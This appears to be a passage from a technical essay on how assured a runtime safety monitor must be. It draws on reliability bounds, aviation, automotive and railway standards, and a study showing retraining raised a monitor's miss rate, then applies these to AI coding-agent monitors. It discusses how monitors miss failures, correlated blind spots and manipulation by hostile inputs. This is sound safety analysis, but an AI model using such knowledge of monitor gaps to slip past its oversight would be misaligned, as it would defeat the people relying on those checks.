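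Littlewood and Rushby argue that hard demands should not link the beliefs in this way. If engineers have a machine-checked proof that the simple part is free of critical faults, the proof covers hard and easy demands alike. That leaves causes that affect both parts, such as a misunderstood requirement or a shared sensor. They put all of this doubt into one number, C, and assume that if such a shared fault exists, both parts are certain to fail. With P_A and P_B as the assessor's average estimates, the bound becomes approximately:

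P(system fails) ≤ C + P_A × P_B

For C they suggest 10⁻⁵, the lowest probability of shared failure that British nuclear guidance recommends claiming. With one in 1,000 for P_A and one in 100 for P_B, the total is 2 × 10⁻⁵, or one in 50,000. In *On the reliability of Monitored Systems*, Rushby uses one in 1,000 for P_B instead and gets 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. So making the simple part ten times less likely to be imperfect cuts the risk by less than half. If both estimates were one in 10,000, their product would be 10⁻⁸, but the total would still be just over 10⁻⁵.

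Littlewood and Rushby say this could mean either that people should distrust claims of extreme reliability or that C is too crude. They acknowledge that C mixes real shared faults with links between the assessor's beliefs, and describe an alternative by Littlewood and Povyakalo that needs no assumption about those links, summed up as "multiply the claims and add the doubts". An assessor who is 95% confident that p_A is below 10⁻⁴, and 90% confident of the same for p_B, can be 85% confident that the system's pfd is below 10⁻⁸. The remaining 15% doubt may not satisfy a regulator.

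The estimates also need evidence. Rushby considers random testing feasible for showing a probability of failure on demand as low as about one in 10,000, whereas showing a rate of one failure in a billion hours would take 114,000 years of testing. *Littlewood and Rushby’s Approach Through Specialist Architecture*, an independent account of the method, stresses that past operation counts as evidence only under strict conditions. The software must stay exactly the same throughout, it must be used in the same way as it will be in future, and someone must detect every failure. Few AI products stay unchanged for long enough to meet the first condition.

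The evidence for P_B would come from formal proofs, close analysis and tests that reveal no failures. A single failure disproves the claim that the part is perfect, and the engineers then have to replace it. Littlewood and Rushby concede that nobody had experience of assessing a probability of imperfection, so their figure of one in 100 is a deliberately cautious guess.

### Almost perfect

Passing tests is poor evidence that a program is perfect. A program that fails once in a hundred million demands would probably pass a million tests too. In *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017) recall from their earlier work that, under the most cautious assumptions, even an infinite run of successes doesn't increase confidence in perfection.

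They therefore replace perfection with "quasi-perfection", which means a pfd no greater than some tiny number ε. For a reactor that makes two demands a year on its protection system for 50 years, an ε of about 10⁻⁴ would give a 99% chance of no failure in its lifetime. If p_B is now the probability that the simple part is not quasi-perfect, the bound becomes:

P(system fails) ≤ ε(1 − p_B) + p_A × p_B

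The second term is the same as before. The first covers the case where the simple part is quasi-perfect but still fails occasionally. The system can't fail unless the simple part does, so its risk in that case is at most ε, even if the complex part fails on exactly the same demands. Setting ε to zero gives the original result.

The bound depends heavily on the choice of ε. If p_A is one in 1,000 and p_B is one in 100, an ε of 10⁻⁷ gives a bound of about 10⁻⁵, practically the same as with perfection. The reactor's ε of 10⁻⁴ gives about 1.1 × 10⁻⁴, roughly eleven times worse. A definition that is good enough for one reactor's lifetime may therefore remove most of the benefit of having two systems.

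With this weaker definition, testing does help, but slowly. In one example from Zhao and colleagues, ε is one in a million and the assessor initially puts the chance that the simple part is perfect at 90% or more. The bound on the probability that it is not quasi-perfect starts at about 10% and falls to 4.7% after 1,000 tests without a failure, 2.5% after 100,000 and roughly one in a million after ten million. If the assessor instead starts with a 22% chance of perfection, the share of the 1986 experiment's versions that never failed in testing, the bound is still 74% after 100,000 tests without a failure.

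A small doubt can also dominate the bound. Suppose an assessor is 95% confident that p_A is below 10⁻⁵ and 95% confident that p_B is below 10⁻², with ε at 10⁻⁷. The guaranteed bound on the average pfd is then about 5%, because the assessor has said nothing about the remaining 5%, in which both parts might fail on every demand. If the assessor is also certain that p_A is no worse than 10⁻³ and p_B no worse than 10⁻¹, the bound drops to about 5 × 10⁻⁶. It therefore helps to ask an assessor how high p_A and p_B could possibly be, as well as how low they probably are.

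### Monitors that act wrongly

At Sizewell B, both systems can bring the reactor to a safe state. A runtime monitor usually has a different job, since the watched function does all the work and the monitor can only raise an alarm or stop it. The system can then fail because the monitor misses a dangerous action or because it intervenes when nothing is wrong. Littlewood and Rushby extend their formula to cover both:

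risk per unit of time ≤ c₁(M₁ + F_A × P_B1) + c₂(M₂ + F_B2 × P_B2)

The first half is the risk from missed failures. It contains the cost of a missed failure (c₁), the rate at which the monitored function becomes unsafe (F_A) and the probability that the monitor has a fault that makes it miss failures (P_B1). The second half is the risk from false interventions. It contains the cost of a false intervention (c₂), the probability that the monitor has a fault that causes them (P_B2) and the rate at which a monitor with such a fault would intervene wrongly (F_B2). M₁ and M₂ are the rates at which mechanisms shared by the function and the monitor, such as a common sensor, cause each kind of failure.

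For missed failures, a P_B1 of one in 1,000 removes most of the risk if the shared mechanisms are reliable. False interventions are harder to justify, because there would be none without the monitor. If they are very harmful, P_B2 may have to be as low as one in a million, although this requirement can be looser if testing shows that false interventions would be rare anyway. The harm from a false intervention, c₂, is small for auto mode, where the agent usually just retries, and much larger for a monitor that could halt a database migration halfway through.

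American Airlines Flight 903 shows how dangerous a monitor's false alarm can be. In May 1997, the pilots of the Airbus A300 were trying to recover from a series of stalls when their main instrument displays temporarily went blank. A monitor had flagged one of the aircraft's data connections as faulty and triggered an automatic reset. It treated any roll faster than 40 degrees a second as implausible, but the stalled aircraft really was rolling that fast.

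The monitor did exactly what its designers had specified, so proving it "perfect" would not have helped. The rule they specified was a poor sign of the fault it was supposed to detect. Littlewood and Rushby say that this kind of mismatch varies from one situation to another, so engineers should measure it as a reliability rather than count it as part of perfection. They conclude that a monitor was probably the wrong solution for this aircraft.

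Efforts to prevent false alarms can cause missed failures. In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped on the way from Hong Kong to London because the tanks that fed them were empty. Other tanks held plenty of fuel, but the computer that controlled fuel transfer could no longer send commands to the pumps. A separate device monitored the fuel level, but the aircraft's warning computer used its output only if both fuel computers were registered as failed, and they were not. Littlewood and Rushby suspect that the designers added this condition to avoid false alarms. Littlewood and Rushby would instead have monitored how the fuel was distributed between the tanks, which would have given an earlier warning and probably few false alarms.

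### When the watched system changes

If a monitor has known gaps, developers might hope to test it once and keep using the result. They would measure its coverage, the share of dangerous situations it prevents from becoming accidents, and multiply the watched system's failure rate by (1 − coverage). After each retraining of the watched system, they would only have to remeasure its failure rate.

Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, show why this can go wrong. They saved a neural network at five stages of its training and paired each version with the same monitor. The monitor used lidar, which the network did not, and braked when a crash was close. Each version drove 2,400 scenarios in a simulator, combining 150 trips with four traffic levels and four random variations. The researchers recorded every drive without the monitor, then replayed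 it with the monitor able to brake in the last two seconds before a crash.

Without the monitor, the network was safest at its second and fifth stages. The fifth version crashed less often than the second at every traffic level, but it crashed more often than the second when both had the monitor.

| Traffic | Crashes per km without the monitor, second → fifth version | Crashes prevented by the monitor | Crashes per km with the monitor |
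|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.50 → 0.29 | 76% → 57% | 0.120 → 0.125 |
| Twice the pedestrians | 0.48 → 0.32 | 73% → 54% | 0.130 → 0.147 |
| Twice the vehicles | 0.69 → 0.51 | 75% → 60% | 0.173 → 0.204 |
| Twice both | 0.74 → 0.55 | 74% → 60% | 0.192 → 0.220 |

Training had mostly removed the kinds of crash that the monitor could prevent. In standard traffic, the network's own crash rate fell by 42%, but the monitor's miss rate rose from 24% to 43%, which was just enough to cancel the improvement. Averaged over the four traffic levels, the monitored car's crash rate rose from 0.154 to 0.174 per kilometre. A prediction based on the old coverage figure would have been 0.107, or 39% too low.

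Terrosi and colleagues present this as proof that the effect can happen and don't claim to know how common it is. Their simulated car was very immature, and even its best version crashed every two to four kilometres without a monitor. Every version was safer with the monitor, but the replay method ruled out crashes caused by false alarms. Training did help overall, since the monitored car was safer in its fifth version than in its first at every traffic level.

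A perfect monitor would not have this problem, because it would catch every failure that its rule covers, whatever mix of failures the new version produced. The developer would only need a new estimate of p_A. For any other monitor, Terrosi and colleagues conclude that developers have to test the whole combination again after each change to the learned component. That is a lot of work if the developer of a coding agent keeps replacing the underlying model. The same monitor could have a higher miss rate on a new model that makes fewer obvious mistakes, and the old test results would not show this.

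The study leaves open whether developers would make matters worse by using the monitor's alarms to train the network. They probably would, because the network would learn to avoid the situations the monitor already catches, while those it misses would produce no alarm to learn from.

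## The assurance level that safety standards require of a monitor

Before anyone builds a monitor, safety standards for aircraft, cars, industrial machinery and railways determine how much evidence is enough to show that it works. Engineers work out the worst harm a failure could cause, then use the standard to find the assurance level required for the watched function, the monitor and any backup.

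### What the aviation levels mean

The main standard for aircraft software is DO-178, whose version B dates from 1992 and version C from about twenty years later. Level A applies to software whose failure could be catastrophic. Levels B, C and D apply to software whose failure could have hazardous, major and minor effects, respectively, and level E to software whose failure would have no effect on safety. As a guide, regulators allow one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours and one major failure per 100,000.

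Rushby (2011), in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, shows where the first figure could come from. A fleet of 100 aircraft of one type, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, flies about ten million hours in total. If each aircraft has ten systems, each with ten possible catastrophic failures, there are 100 ways to lose an aircraft. For the fleet to reach retirement without such an accident, each of these failures can happen no more than about once in a billion hours.

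DO-178B describes 66 objectives, which include reviews, tests and records that connect each requirement to the code. Level A software has to meet all 66, level B 65, level C 57 and level D 28. The objectives concern whether the software is correct, and none of them measures how often it fails. Rushby uses the idea of possible perfection to connect the objectives to the failure rate. In his account, software that meets more objectives is more likely to have no critical fault.

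He doubts that level A delivers one failure in a billion hours. The software involved in several known incidents had flown far fewer than a billion hours, so the true rate may be one failure in ten million hours or worse. If heavy testing ensures that even a faulty program fails only once in 1,000 opportunities, the chance that a level A program contains a critical fault would be about one in 10,000. These are rough guesses, but a monitor that good would still add a great deal of safety.

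Rushby also reports that essentially all failures of flight software came from wrong requirements and none from programming errors. A level A monitor could therefore implement a wrong requirement correctly, as the A300's monitor did when it blanked the pilots' displays.

### The conditions for a monitor in an aircraft

A monitor that disconnects a faulty function turns a wrong output into no output, which is often less dangerous. An autopilot that pitches the nose down near the ground could kill everyone on board, whereas one that switches itself off and alerts the pilots may only increase their workload. DO-178B therefore allows engineers to lower the monitored function to the level appropriate for its loss, so the autopilot might drop from level A to level C.

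The monitor has to meet three conditions before engineers can take this credit:

1. The monitor's own level matches the most severe failure of the function it watches.
2. It detects the faults it is there to detect under all necessary conditions.
3. The failure that causes the danger does not also disable the monitor or the mechanism that it triggers.

*Certification Aspects of Runtime Assurance for Urban Air Mobility*, by Torens, Nagarajan and colleagues, applies the first condition to air taxis and drones. It concludes that runtime assurance can reduce the assurance level of a complex function, but that engineers must develop the monitor to the highest level required of that function.

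*Monitor Actuator Pair Design Pattern* (2014), a blog post about embedded software, quotes the third condition and describes how engineers usually meet it. They put the monitor on a separate chip and give it a way to act that doesn't depend on the function it monitors. For example, a monitor for a car's throttle should reset the throttle computer through a dedicated wire rather than send it a restart request, which a faulty computer may not act on. The throttle software should also be unable to block the reset, even if it malfunctions.

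DO-178C retains the section on safety monitoring. It also makes explicit that higher-level software needs protection against bad data from lower-level software, according to the *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014), a guide by the US aviation regulator, the FAA. A monitor reads the outputs of a function that engineers trust less, so it must be able to handle an output that is missing, late or nonsensical.

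### Level A over level C

DO-178 covers software, while its companion, ARP4754, covers the design of the aircraft and its systems. Fenn and colleagues compare the levels that current practice under ARP4754 would assign in several designs. With no monitor, the function has to meet the full requirement alone. Adding a monitor that can disconnect the function gives the arrangement already mentioned, with a level A monitor over a level C function.

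In a conventional system with a backup but no monitor, the main function normally takes level A and the backup level C. Fenn and colleagues suggest reversing this for a neural network, so that the backup has level A. If the design has both a monitor and a backup, both must meet the full requirement. This makes sense because the aircraft depends on the monitor to notice the failure and then on the backup to keep flying, so a weakness in either would make the other ineffective.

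Current practice requires the network to have some assurance of its own, even when the monitor, switch and backup are all level A. Fenn and colleagues list a third condition for runtime assurance at this level, in addition to the complete detection and isolation discussed earlier, which is that the network must reach at least level C.

Fenn and colleagues are unsure whether a network can meet that condition. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (2022) argues that machine-learned software can satisfy the objectives for level D, despite major conflicts between machine learning and the development process DO-178C expects. But level C has about twice as many objectives, so even if that argument succeeds, a network paired with a level A monitor would still fall short of the rules.

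The monitor can also depend on work done to a lower assurance level. Suppose a network's developers find in testing that it misreads runways when visibility falls below 500 metres. Engineers then program the monitor to switch to the backup below that distance. They can implement this rule to level A, but the 500-metre figure comes from tests done to the network's less demanding level. If the true limit is 700 metres, the monitor will always switch too late, even though it meets its specification. Fenn and colleagues raise this problem in general terms, and it undermines the usual assumption that a monitor costs much less to assure than the function it watches.

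### Why engineers can take the credit only once

Engineers can add monitors at several levels of a design. For example, one monitor may check an aircraft's whole landing system, and another inside that system may check a neural network. Fenn and colleagues point out that engineers can use such an arrangement to lower an assurance level only once.

For example, the aircraft's designers might lower the landing system's assurance level from A to C because a separate level A system checks its path. The team that builds the landing system cannot then use its own internal monitor to justify lowering the network from C to E, though the monitor may still be useful.

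Without this rule, a few layers of monitoring could reduce the network's required level to nothing, even though its failure could still contribute to a crash. Each reduction also depends on a monitor catching the weaker function's errors, and two monitors may miss the same ones. Suppose a company tests its coding agent less strictly because a classifier checks each action. By the same reasoning, the company would need a new argument to relax the tests again on the grounds that the agent also reviews its own plans.

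### Drones and runtime assurance

The level a monitor needs depends on the possible harm, so not every monitor needs level A. European drone rules tie the level to the risk of the flight, which depends on what is below the drone and what else is in the air. Torens and colleagues cite a proposal from the European regulator, EASA, that for a class of medium-risk flights would require level C for any function whose failure would directly cause a loss of control. A monitor for such a function would then also need level C. They also mention an earlier design in which a level C monitor supervises two dissimilar level D components, an arrangement whose requirements machine learning might realistically meet.

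The standards organisation ASTM has a standard for runtime assurance in drones, F3269-21. ASTM describes it as covering functions that were not developed to traditional aerospace standards, including off-the-shelf products, and one appendix covers an autopilot that uses machine learning. According to ASTM's summary, the standard requires an input manager, a safety monitor, a switch and recovery functions. It appears more permissive than the practice Fenn and colleagues describe, since the monitored function doesn't start with any assurance level. But it applies to unmanned aircraft, and the parts around the function still have to be trustworthy enough for the flight.

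Companies hope that this will make learned components easier to update. Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) describes the goal as an agreement with the FAA that would let a drone's maker keep changing the complex function without having the whole vehicle recertified, as long as the monitors met the ASTM standard. NASA and the FAA funded *Run Time Assurance as an Alternate Concept to Contemporary Development Assurance Processes* (Peterson, DeVore and colleagues, 2020), which worked through the same electric air taxi design under both the usual process and runtime assurance. The experiment with retrained driving networks is a reason for caution, though, because an approval based on the monitor's old miss rate might no longer be sound after an update.

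Another way to satisfy the rules is to limit what an untrusted function can influence. In the main example from Torens and colleagues, a drone avoids other aircraft using the positions those aircraft broadcast. These positions are precise, but a faulty or malicious transmitter could send false ones. A monitor therefore compares each position with a second sensor's reading. The two must agree to within a quarter of a nautical mile in distance and 200 feet in altitude, with a further limit on direction, and the monitor must repeat the check every ten seconds. The drone may use an unconfirmed position for a caution message, where a mistake would do little harm, but not for an automatic manoeuvre.

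### How car makers can split a requirement

ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, has four levels, from ASIL A, the least demanding, to ASIL D. (The letters run in the opposite direction to those in aviation.) Below them is QM, short for quality management, which means normal good engineering with no safety level. Engineers can divide one safety requirement between two sufficiently independent parts, each with a lower level than the original. George (2019), in *C2000 MCU SafeTI control solutions*, a paper from the chip maker Texas Instruments, reproduces the permitted combinations:

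| Original requirement | Permitted combinations |
|---|---|
| ASIL D | D + QM, C + A, or B + B |
| ASIL C | C + QM, or B + A |
| ASIL B | B + QM, or A + A |
| ASIL A | A + QM |

The standard keeps the original level in brackets, so B(D) means a part developed to ASIL B that helps meet an ASIL D requirement.

When one part performs the intended function and the other is a safety mechanism that monitors it, the standard recommends giving the safety mechanism the higher of the two levels, because it is normally smaller and simpler. The table alone would also let engineers put an ASIL A monitor over an ASIL C function and claim ASIL D for the pair. The clearest case of the recommendation is the D + QM combination, where the function is an ordinary one and the monitor carries the entire requirement. George gives the example of an electric car whose motor control runs on a QM chip while a separate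 ASIL D chip can cut the power.

All of these combinations depend on independence, and George uses a steering lock to show how easily a design can lose it. The lock is a bolt that stops a thief from turning the wheel. If it engaged while the car was moving, the driver could not steer, so preventing this is an ASIL D requirement. One chip drives the bolt, and a second chip allows it to move only when the car has stopped. In the flawed version, the second chip gets the car's speed from the first. If the first chip fails, it can try to drive the bolt while reporting that the car is stationary, and the second chip will then allow the bolt to move.

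The corrected design connects the second chip directly to the part of the car's network that carries the speed. With that change, two ASIL B chips can meet the ASIL D requirement. The chips themselves are no better than before, so the improvement comes entirely from the connection. (George's company sells chips for such designs, but the example doesn't depend on whose chips the car uses.)

ISO 26262 requires engineers to look for such problems by analyzing dependent failures. These are either common-cause failures, such as a power cut that stops both chips, or cascading failures, in which one part's failure leads to another's. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (Morikawa and Matsubara, 2020) applies this analysis to AI. If engineers find and remove the causes of both kinds of failure, they can treat the learned component as having no safety role. The monitor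 must then meet the assurance level that the component would otherwise have needed.

Morikawa and Matsubara also consider replacing the monitor with three or more different networks. ISO 26262 treats a combination of three or more independent faults as safe because it is so unlikely, and they hope that simultaneous errors by three networks could qualify. But the only way they know to reduce a component's assigned ASIL is to split the requirement, so each network might still need the original level. The networks would also have to fail independently, and the experiments with separately written programs give little reason to assume that they would.

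### Monitors that check for hidden faults

A monitor can stop working without anyone noticing. If a car's brake monitor fails in March, the car drives normally, and the missing protection doesn't matter until the brakes fail in June. Engineers call the monitor's fault latent. The blog that published *Monitor Actuator Pair Design Pattern* advises elsewhere that faults that can accumulate undetected should be treated as seriously as a single fault that makes the system unsafe.

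Cars therefore contain mechanisms that look for hidden faults, such as a test of the brake monitor each time the car starts. ISO 26262 does accept a lower level for a mechanism that only prevents faults from staying hidden. The mechanism needs at least ASIL B if the requirement is ASIL D, and at least ASIL A if the requirement is ASIL B or C. If the requirement is ASIL A, normal quality management is enough.

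This test can have a lower level only because its failure causes no harm unless the brake monitor and the brakes also fail. The brake monitor gets no such reduction, because it has to act when the brakes fail. This is probably the clearest case in which a standard lets a checker have a lower level than the thing it checks.

### Industrial machinery and trains

IEC 61508 is the general functional safety standard for industry, and ISO 26262 grew out of it. IEC 61508 defines four safety integrity levels, from SIL 1 to SIL 4. For a protection system that rarely has to act, SIL 3 corresponds to a probability of failure on demand between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000. A plant commonly has an ordinary controller that runs it and a separate protection system that shuts it down. The SIL applies to the protection system, and engineers may claim only modest reliability for the controller.

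The standard also allows two independent parts to support a claim one level higher than either could alone, so two SIL 1 parts can meet SIL 2, and two SIL 2 parts can meet SIL 3. George notes that a SIL 2 part and a SIL 1 part do not add up to SIL 3, so a monitor one level below the function it watches doesn't raise the level of the pair. In a car, by contrast, an ASIL B part and an ASIL A part can together meet ASIL C.

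The other limit, which resembles aviation's once-only rule, is that engineers may not combine two SIL 1 parts into SIL 2 and then combine the result with another SIL 2 part to claim SIL 3. Under ISO 26262, by contrast, engineers can split a requirement repeatedly. On paper, an ASIL D requirement could become two ASIL B requirements and then four ASIL A requirements. But the four parts would all need to be sufficiently independent of one another, which becomes harder to show with each split.

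Railways use SILs too, and they separate driving from protection more sharply than cars do. On an automated line, one system accelerates and brakes the train to keep to the timetable. Another, called automatic train protection, applies the emergency brake if the train exceeds its speed limit or goes farther than it is allowed to. The protection system normally has SIL 4, while the driving system often has SIL 2 or no safety level. If the driving system commands too high a speed, the protection system will stop the train, so the error is a nuisance rather than a hazard.

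A simple monitor is easier to build for a railway than for most AI systems. A train follows a track, the protection system can calculate its braking distance, and stopping is usually safe. A rule as simple as "do not pass this point" covers most of the danger, and a small program can enforce it regardless of how the driving system works. A coding agent's authority rarely has such clear limits.

### The rule and its exceptions

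The table brings these arrangements together. "Carries the claim" means that the safety argument fails if that part doesn't do its job.

| Arrangement | Level of the watched function | Level of the monitor | What carries the safety claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft: monitor disconnects the function | C | A | The monitor |
| Aircraft: runtime assurance | C or higher | A | The monitor, switch and backup |
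| Drone: monitor over two dissimilar components | D for each | C | Mainly the monitor |
| Car: ordinary function with a safety monitor | QM | ASIL D | The monitor |
| Car: equal split of an ASIL D requirement | ASIL B | ASIL B | Both parts together |
| Car: check for hidden faults in an ASIL D system | ASIL D | ASIL B | The system that the check examines |
| Industry: protection system over ordinary control | None | The full required SIL | The protection system |
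| Industry: two independent parts | SIL 2 | SIL 2 | Both parts together, for SIL 3 |
| Railway: train protection over automatic driving | Often none or SIL 2 | SIL 4 | The protection system |

In most of these cases the monitor has a higher assurance level than the function it watches, because the full required level goes to whatever prevents the harm. Engineers add a monitor so that they can rely on it instead of on something more complicated, and they would gain nothing from this if the evidence for the monitor were weak.

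The exceptions fit this explanation. When two parts share the requirement, each can have a lower level because both would have to fail. A check for hidden faults can have a lower level because the main protection is still in place. If the watched function already meets the full requirement alone, engineers can add a monitor of any quality, as long as they claim no credit for it and it cannot make things worse, as a false alarm would if it shut down a working engine.

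None of these standards allows a safety claim to rely entirely on a monitor below the required level. They allow weaker monitors in supporting roles, but engineers must state which part of the system they are relying on. An AI company that cites its monitor as the reason an agent is safe to deploy is relying on the monitor for its safety claim, whatever level of testing the monitor has had.

### Standards written for AI

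The older standards contain little about learned components, and much of that weighs against using them. Morikawa and Matsubara note that IEC 61508 does not recommend AI for correcting faults, and they read the functional safety standards as ruling out requirements that a component meets only with some probability. In 2020, they could find no technical document with concrete requirements for making such components comply.

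Standards bodies have since begun to address this gap. In January 2024, ISO and IEC published TR 5469, a technical report on functional safety and AI. It describes designs in which a supervision function keeps an AI component within safe limits, but as a technical report it only offers guidance. A planned specification, TS 22440, is meant to set requirements, but it was still a draft in 2025. For cars, ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends the existing approach to AI components and leaves the ASILs and the rules for splitting them to ISO 26262.

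Aviation has moved more slowly. A joint committee of SAE and EUROCAE, the American and European bodies that publish many aviation standards, has been working since 2019 on a process for developing machine-learned aircraft systems. Fenn and colleagues found that the early proposals from this committee and from EASA concentrated on the development process and contained little about how a design should divide responsibility between a network and its monitor. In November 2025 EASA opened a consultation on more detailed rules for trustworthy AI.

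Writing standards slowly may have benefits. In *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021), engineers from companies such as Airbus, Renault and the French railway SNCF, point out that experts wrote the existing standards carefully, step by step and by consensus. They want standards for machine learning to develop in the same way, with data scientists involved from the start. That pace worked for aircraft, whose generations are 10 or 20 years apart, but AI developers may replace a model several times while a committee is still revising its draft.

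UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, avoids some of this problem because it doesn't fix a level for each part. Instead, the developer writes an argument for the product's safety, called a safety case, and has to justify whatever role the monitor plays in it. Developers can therefore, at least in principle, argue for a monitor that the older standards would reject, and the assessor has to judge whether the argument is sound.

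## Whether a monitor of lower assurance can give reliable oversight

The standards limit what engineers may claim for a weak monitor, but they don't say whether it is worth having. A company with an agent already in use and a monitor that nobody has tested properly might want to switch the monitor on anyway. It could argue as follows:

1. A monitor helps if it catches failures that would otherwise go through.
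2. How much it helps depends on its miss rate for those failures, not on its assurance level.
3. Checking work can be easier than doing it, so even a modest monitor may have a low miss rate.
4. A monitor with less assurance than the system it watches can therefore reduce risk.
5. The company can therefore rely on it for oversight.

The first four steps are mostly right, with some qualifications, but the fifth doesn't follow from them.

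### Testing the premises

The first premise leaves out the harm a monitor can do. Suppose an agent takes a million actions, 1,000 of them dangerous, and a weak monitor catches half of the dangerous ones while wrongly blocking 0.4% of the rest. It stops 500 dangerous actions and 3,996 acceptable ones, or about eight wrong blocks for every correct one. If the average wrong block does more than an eighth as much harm as a dangerous action, the company would be safer without the monitor. For a coding agent that tries again after being blocked, a wrong block does far less harm than that, so even this weak monitor is worth having.

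A monitor of lower assurance can be reliable, because an assurance level grades the evidence for a monitor and not its performance. A filter that a programmer wrote in an afternoon might catch 99% of an agent's failures. It would then prevent as much harm as a filter with the same miss rate and five years of testing, but nobody would know that it did. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) use "guard" for a monitor that can intervene, and they accept that an unassured guard still adds redundancy. They object that engineers can't validate the assumption that the guard and the AI fail independently, so they can't say how much protection the guard adds.

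Some tasks are easier to check than to do. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, point out that conventional software can check the answers to some problems that only AI can solve. For example, planning routes for 200 lorries means searching a huge number of combinations, but checking that no lorry is overloaded and no driver exceeds the legal hours takes little more than addition, although it doesn't show that the plan is a good one. They also suggest running several copies of a model on slightly different inputs. If a model that screens loan applications changes its answer when only the applicant's name changes, the monitor can detect that something is wrong without knowing who deserves a loan, but it would miss a mistake that the model makes every time.

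For other tasks, checking is about as hard as doing. To confirm that a summary of 50 documents omits nothing important, a monitor has to read the documents. Fenn and colleagues found a similar problem in a self-driving car design that replaces uncertain estimates, such as how slippery the road is, with worst-case values. One version of the design accepts more uncertainty in low-risk situations, but recognising those situations usually requires the same kind of perception that the design was supposed to make safe. Fenn and colleagues also warn that if deciding whether to switch to a backup takes complex judgement, the monitor and switch become at least as hard to assure as the function they guard.

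The third premise also gives less support to weak monitors than it seems to. A check that is easy to carry out is usually easy to assure. The lorry checker might be a few hundred lines of ordinary code, so the company would have little excuse for not testing it thoroughly. When a check is hard, low assurance is more understandable, but there is less reason to expect a low miss rate.

### From reducing risk to carrying the claim

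In the safety-argument templates that Bloomfield and colleagues wrote for Dstl, a step from evidence to a claim needs a "side claim", which justifies treating the evidence as sufficient. The company's fifth step goes from evidence that the monitor reduces risk to the claim that the agent is safe enough to use. It lacks a side claim that the remaining risk is low enough given the possible harm.

This side claim can fail because the monitor misses too many dangerous failures. Suppose an agent would do serious damage in one task out of 100, and the company can accept one in 100,000. The monitor can then miss at most one in 1,000 of the dangerous failures. A monitor that misses one in ten cuts the risk by 90%, to one task in 1,000, which is still 100 times the acceptable rate.

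The monitor might also be good enough without the company being able to show it. If it caught all 30 failures in a test, the company could rule out a miss rate above about 10% at 95% confidence, but it needs to rule out a rate above one in 1,000. For that, the monitor would have to catch about 3,000 representative failures without missing any. With one failure per 100 tasks, the company would need about 300,000 tasks to collect that many, and someone would have to identify the failures without relying on the monitor.

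The templates call these two kinds of doubt rebutting and undercutting defeaters. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe that a claim is false, and an undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports it. An assurance level is a judgement about evidence, so either kind is enough to stop a monitor from reaching the required level, even if nothing has gone wrong yet.

The same monitor can therefore be a sensible extra precaution at one company and a poor justification for running an agent at another. One company might give its agent access only to copies of its data, test it until the remaining risk is acceptable, and then add an experimental monitor. Another might give an untested agent the password to its live database because the monitor is in place. If the monitor fails, the first company is left with a risk it had already accepted, while the second is left with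 a risk that nobody accepted. If a company wouldn't run the agent with the monitor switched off, its safety claim depends on the monitor, which then has to meet the level of assurance that the potential harm requires.

A design with a modestly assured guard and a highly assured backup falls between these cases. Bloomfield and Rushby allow engineers with modest confidence in the guard to claim that it reduces the demands on the backup. For example, a chemical plant run by an AI might need 100 emergency shutdowns a year, and a guard that detects trouble early might reduce this to 20. The plant avoids the cost and strain of 80 shutdowns. Its engineers should still make sure that the shutdown system can handle all 100, because they will all be needed if the guard stops working.

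### When a wrong shutdown is dangerous

A monitor added as an extra safeguard can still cause harm by intervening wrongly. Suppose an AI adjusts the dose of a hospital patient's blood-pressure drug, and a monitor can stop the pump. The monitor wrongly stops it once every 10,000 hours, and one in ten of these stops seriously harms the patient, so the monitor causes one serious injury every 100,000 hours. If the AI alone would cause one every 200,000 hours, the patient is worse off with the monitor, even if it catches every error the AI makes.

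A company that can't show that wrong stops are rare enough could limit what the monitor can do. The monitor might call a nurse or block further increases in the dose, but not stop the pump. This makes a lower-assurance monitor much easier to justify, though calling a nurse only helps if one can arrive in time.

### When people relax

The calculations so far assume that nothing else changes when a company adds a monitor. Bloomfield and Rushby discuss automation bias, the tendency of people to accept a machine's output over their own judgement. This bias can cancel the benefit of a monitor that works as intended.

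Suppose a reviewer working alone catches 80% of an agent's errors and misses 20%. The company adds a monitor that catches 60%, and she now sees only the work it lets through. If she is as careful as before and the remaining errors are no harder to spot, the two together miss 8%. But if she assumes the monitor has caught anything serious, and her own catch rate falls to 40%, they miss 24%. Adding the monitor increases the share of errors missed if her catch rate falls below 50%.

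To find out whether a monitor makes reviewers less careful, a company would have to plant errors in real work and measure how many get past both the monitor and the reviewer, since testing the monitor alone would not show this. It would also need to know how careful the reviewers were before it introduced the monitor. Users of Claude Code were already accepting nearly every permission prompt before auto mode, so auto mode probably could not have made them much less careful.

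Developers can also become less careful once they have a monitor. Fenn and colleagues describe "practical drift" in aviation, where people reduce safety margins to improve performance, and the reductions accumulate until the operation is riskier than regulators approved, although everyone still presumes it is safe. An AI company could drift in the same way if it added a monitor as an extra precaution, then gave the agent more permissions because the monitor had reported few problems, and later shortened the agent's tests. The safety claim would then depend on the monitor, although nobody had decided that it should. To prevent this, the company could record what it relies on the monitor for and require a new assessment before that changes.

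### Several weak monitors together

If one weak monitor isn't enough, a company might add more. Three monitors that each miss 30% of failures would together miss only 2.7%, provided their misses were independent.

But suppose that 20% of the agent's failures are of a kind that none of the monitors can recognise, and that each monitor misses 12.5% of the others. Each monitor still misses 30% overall, so its individual test results are the same as before, but together the monitors miss about 20.2%. Adding more monitors of the same kind can't bring this below 20%, but it does keep increasing false alarms. Three monitors that each flag a different 1% of acceptable actions will together block 3%.

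In their report on autonomous road vehicles, Bloomfield and colleagues call diversity a sound principle and recommend it particularly for safety mechanisms, but they want developers to weigh it against the added complexity and larger attack surface. For example, every monitor that reads the same web pages as an agent is another program that a hostile page might manipulate.

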